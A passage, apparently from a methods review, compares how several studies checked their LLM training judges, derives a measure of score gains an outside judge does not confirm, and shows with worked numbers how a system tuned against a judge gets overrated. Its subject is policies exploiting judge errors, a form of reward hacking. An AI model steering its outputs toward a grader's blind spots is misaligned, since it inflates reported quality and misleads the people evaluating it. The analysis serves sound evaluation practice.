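| Bhattarai and colleagues | Benchmarks with answer keys | Starting model and trained policy |
| Bao and colleagues | Comparisons by GPT-4o-mini | Both, but not for the LLaMA-2 model with the largest gains |
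| Song and colleagues | Re-scoring by DeepSeek | Final policy only |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Ratings by three people | Responses from throughout training, weighted towards the end |
| *MedAD-R1* | Human annotations used to calibrate the training judge | None from the trained policy, since calibration came before training |

Calibration before training misses any later error drift. A check on the final policy alone can detect the resulting errors but can't show how much of the rise in the score they explain. Let T and T′ be the training judge's average scores before and after training, and R and R′ the outside judge's. The part of the rise that the outside judge doesn't confirm is

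(T′ − T) − (R′ − R)

Suppose the training judge's average rises from 0.40 to 0.80 and the outside judge's from 0.45 to 0.75. The averages are only 0.05 apart both before and after training, but the outside judge's rose by 0.30, so a quarter of the training judge's 0.40 rise is unconfirmed. Song and colleagues compared the two judges only after training. To calculate the unconfirmed part, they also needed scores from both judges for the starting model's conversations in the same scenarios. This matters less for their main result, because Claude scored both the untrained model and the final policy.

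The human check by Eshuijs and colleagues included outputs from early and late in training, but they report agreement only for the combined sample. With 50 responses in each setting, splitting the sample would have given only a rough idea of whether the judge's errors had changed.

### Husain's and Dietz's positions

Two more general positions on reusing a judge appear to conflict. Hamel Husain, a consultant who teaches developers to evaluate AI products, argues that one model may both do a task and judge the results if its judgments match human labels on a held-out set. Laura Dietz, a computer scientist who studies information retrieval, argues that once systems share the judge's signal, the evaluation rewards closeness to the judge.

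Much of the conflict between Husain's rule and Dietz's objection comes from treating two different situations as one. Husain's rule is about which model does the judging. Suppose a company uses a model to summarize customer calls and, with different instructions, to flag summaries that leave out the customer's request. The company doesn't use the flags to train the model or select summaries. If the model is too lenient towards its own summaries, human labels on a sample of them will reveal it. Dietz's objection has little force here because the judge hasn't influenced the summaries.

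Dietz's argument concerns whether a system has already used the judge that grades it. A search engine might use a judge to identify relevant documents, rank those first, and then be graded by the same judge. This can be a problem even when the search engine and the judge are different models. A small ranking model trained on the judge's verdicts would have a similar advantage.

In that situation, a judge can satisfy Husain's condition and still rank systems wrongly. Suppose two systems each return good results 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the good results from both. It accepts 10% of the bad results from the first system but 50% from the second, which used the judge to select its results. The first system then scores 66% and the second 78%, although they are equally good. On a held-out set with equal numbers of results from each system, the judge would agree with the human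 labels 84% of the time, which a developer might reasonably consider good enough. Calculating the error rates separately for each system would reveal the problem.

The two positions do conflict when a developer keeps revising a system to raise the judge's score. Husain's condition, read literally, still holds as long as the judge matches the held-out labels, even if those labels describe outputs from before the revisions. On Dietz's view, each revision can move the system closer to the judge without making it better. The possibility of error drift favours Dietz's view.

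Having people label new outputs after each major revision would more than meet Husain's condition and answer much of Dietz's objection. Comparisons with other systems would be fair only if people also labelled those systems' outputs. Using a separate judge, as *MedAD-R1* did, addresses Dietz's concern directly, but only if the new judge doesn't reward the same mistakes. Eshuijs and colleagues come closest to satisfying both positions, because they used a separate judge and compared it with human ratings of the trained models' own responses.
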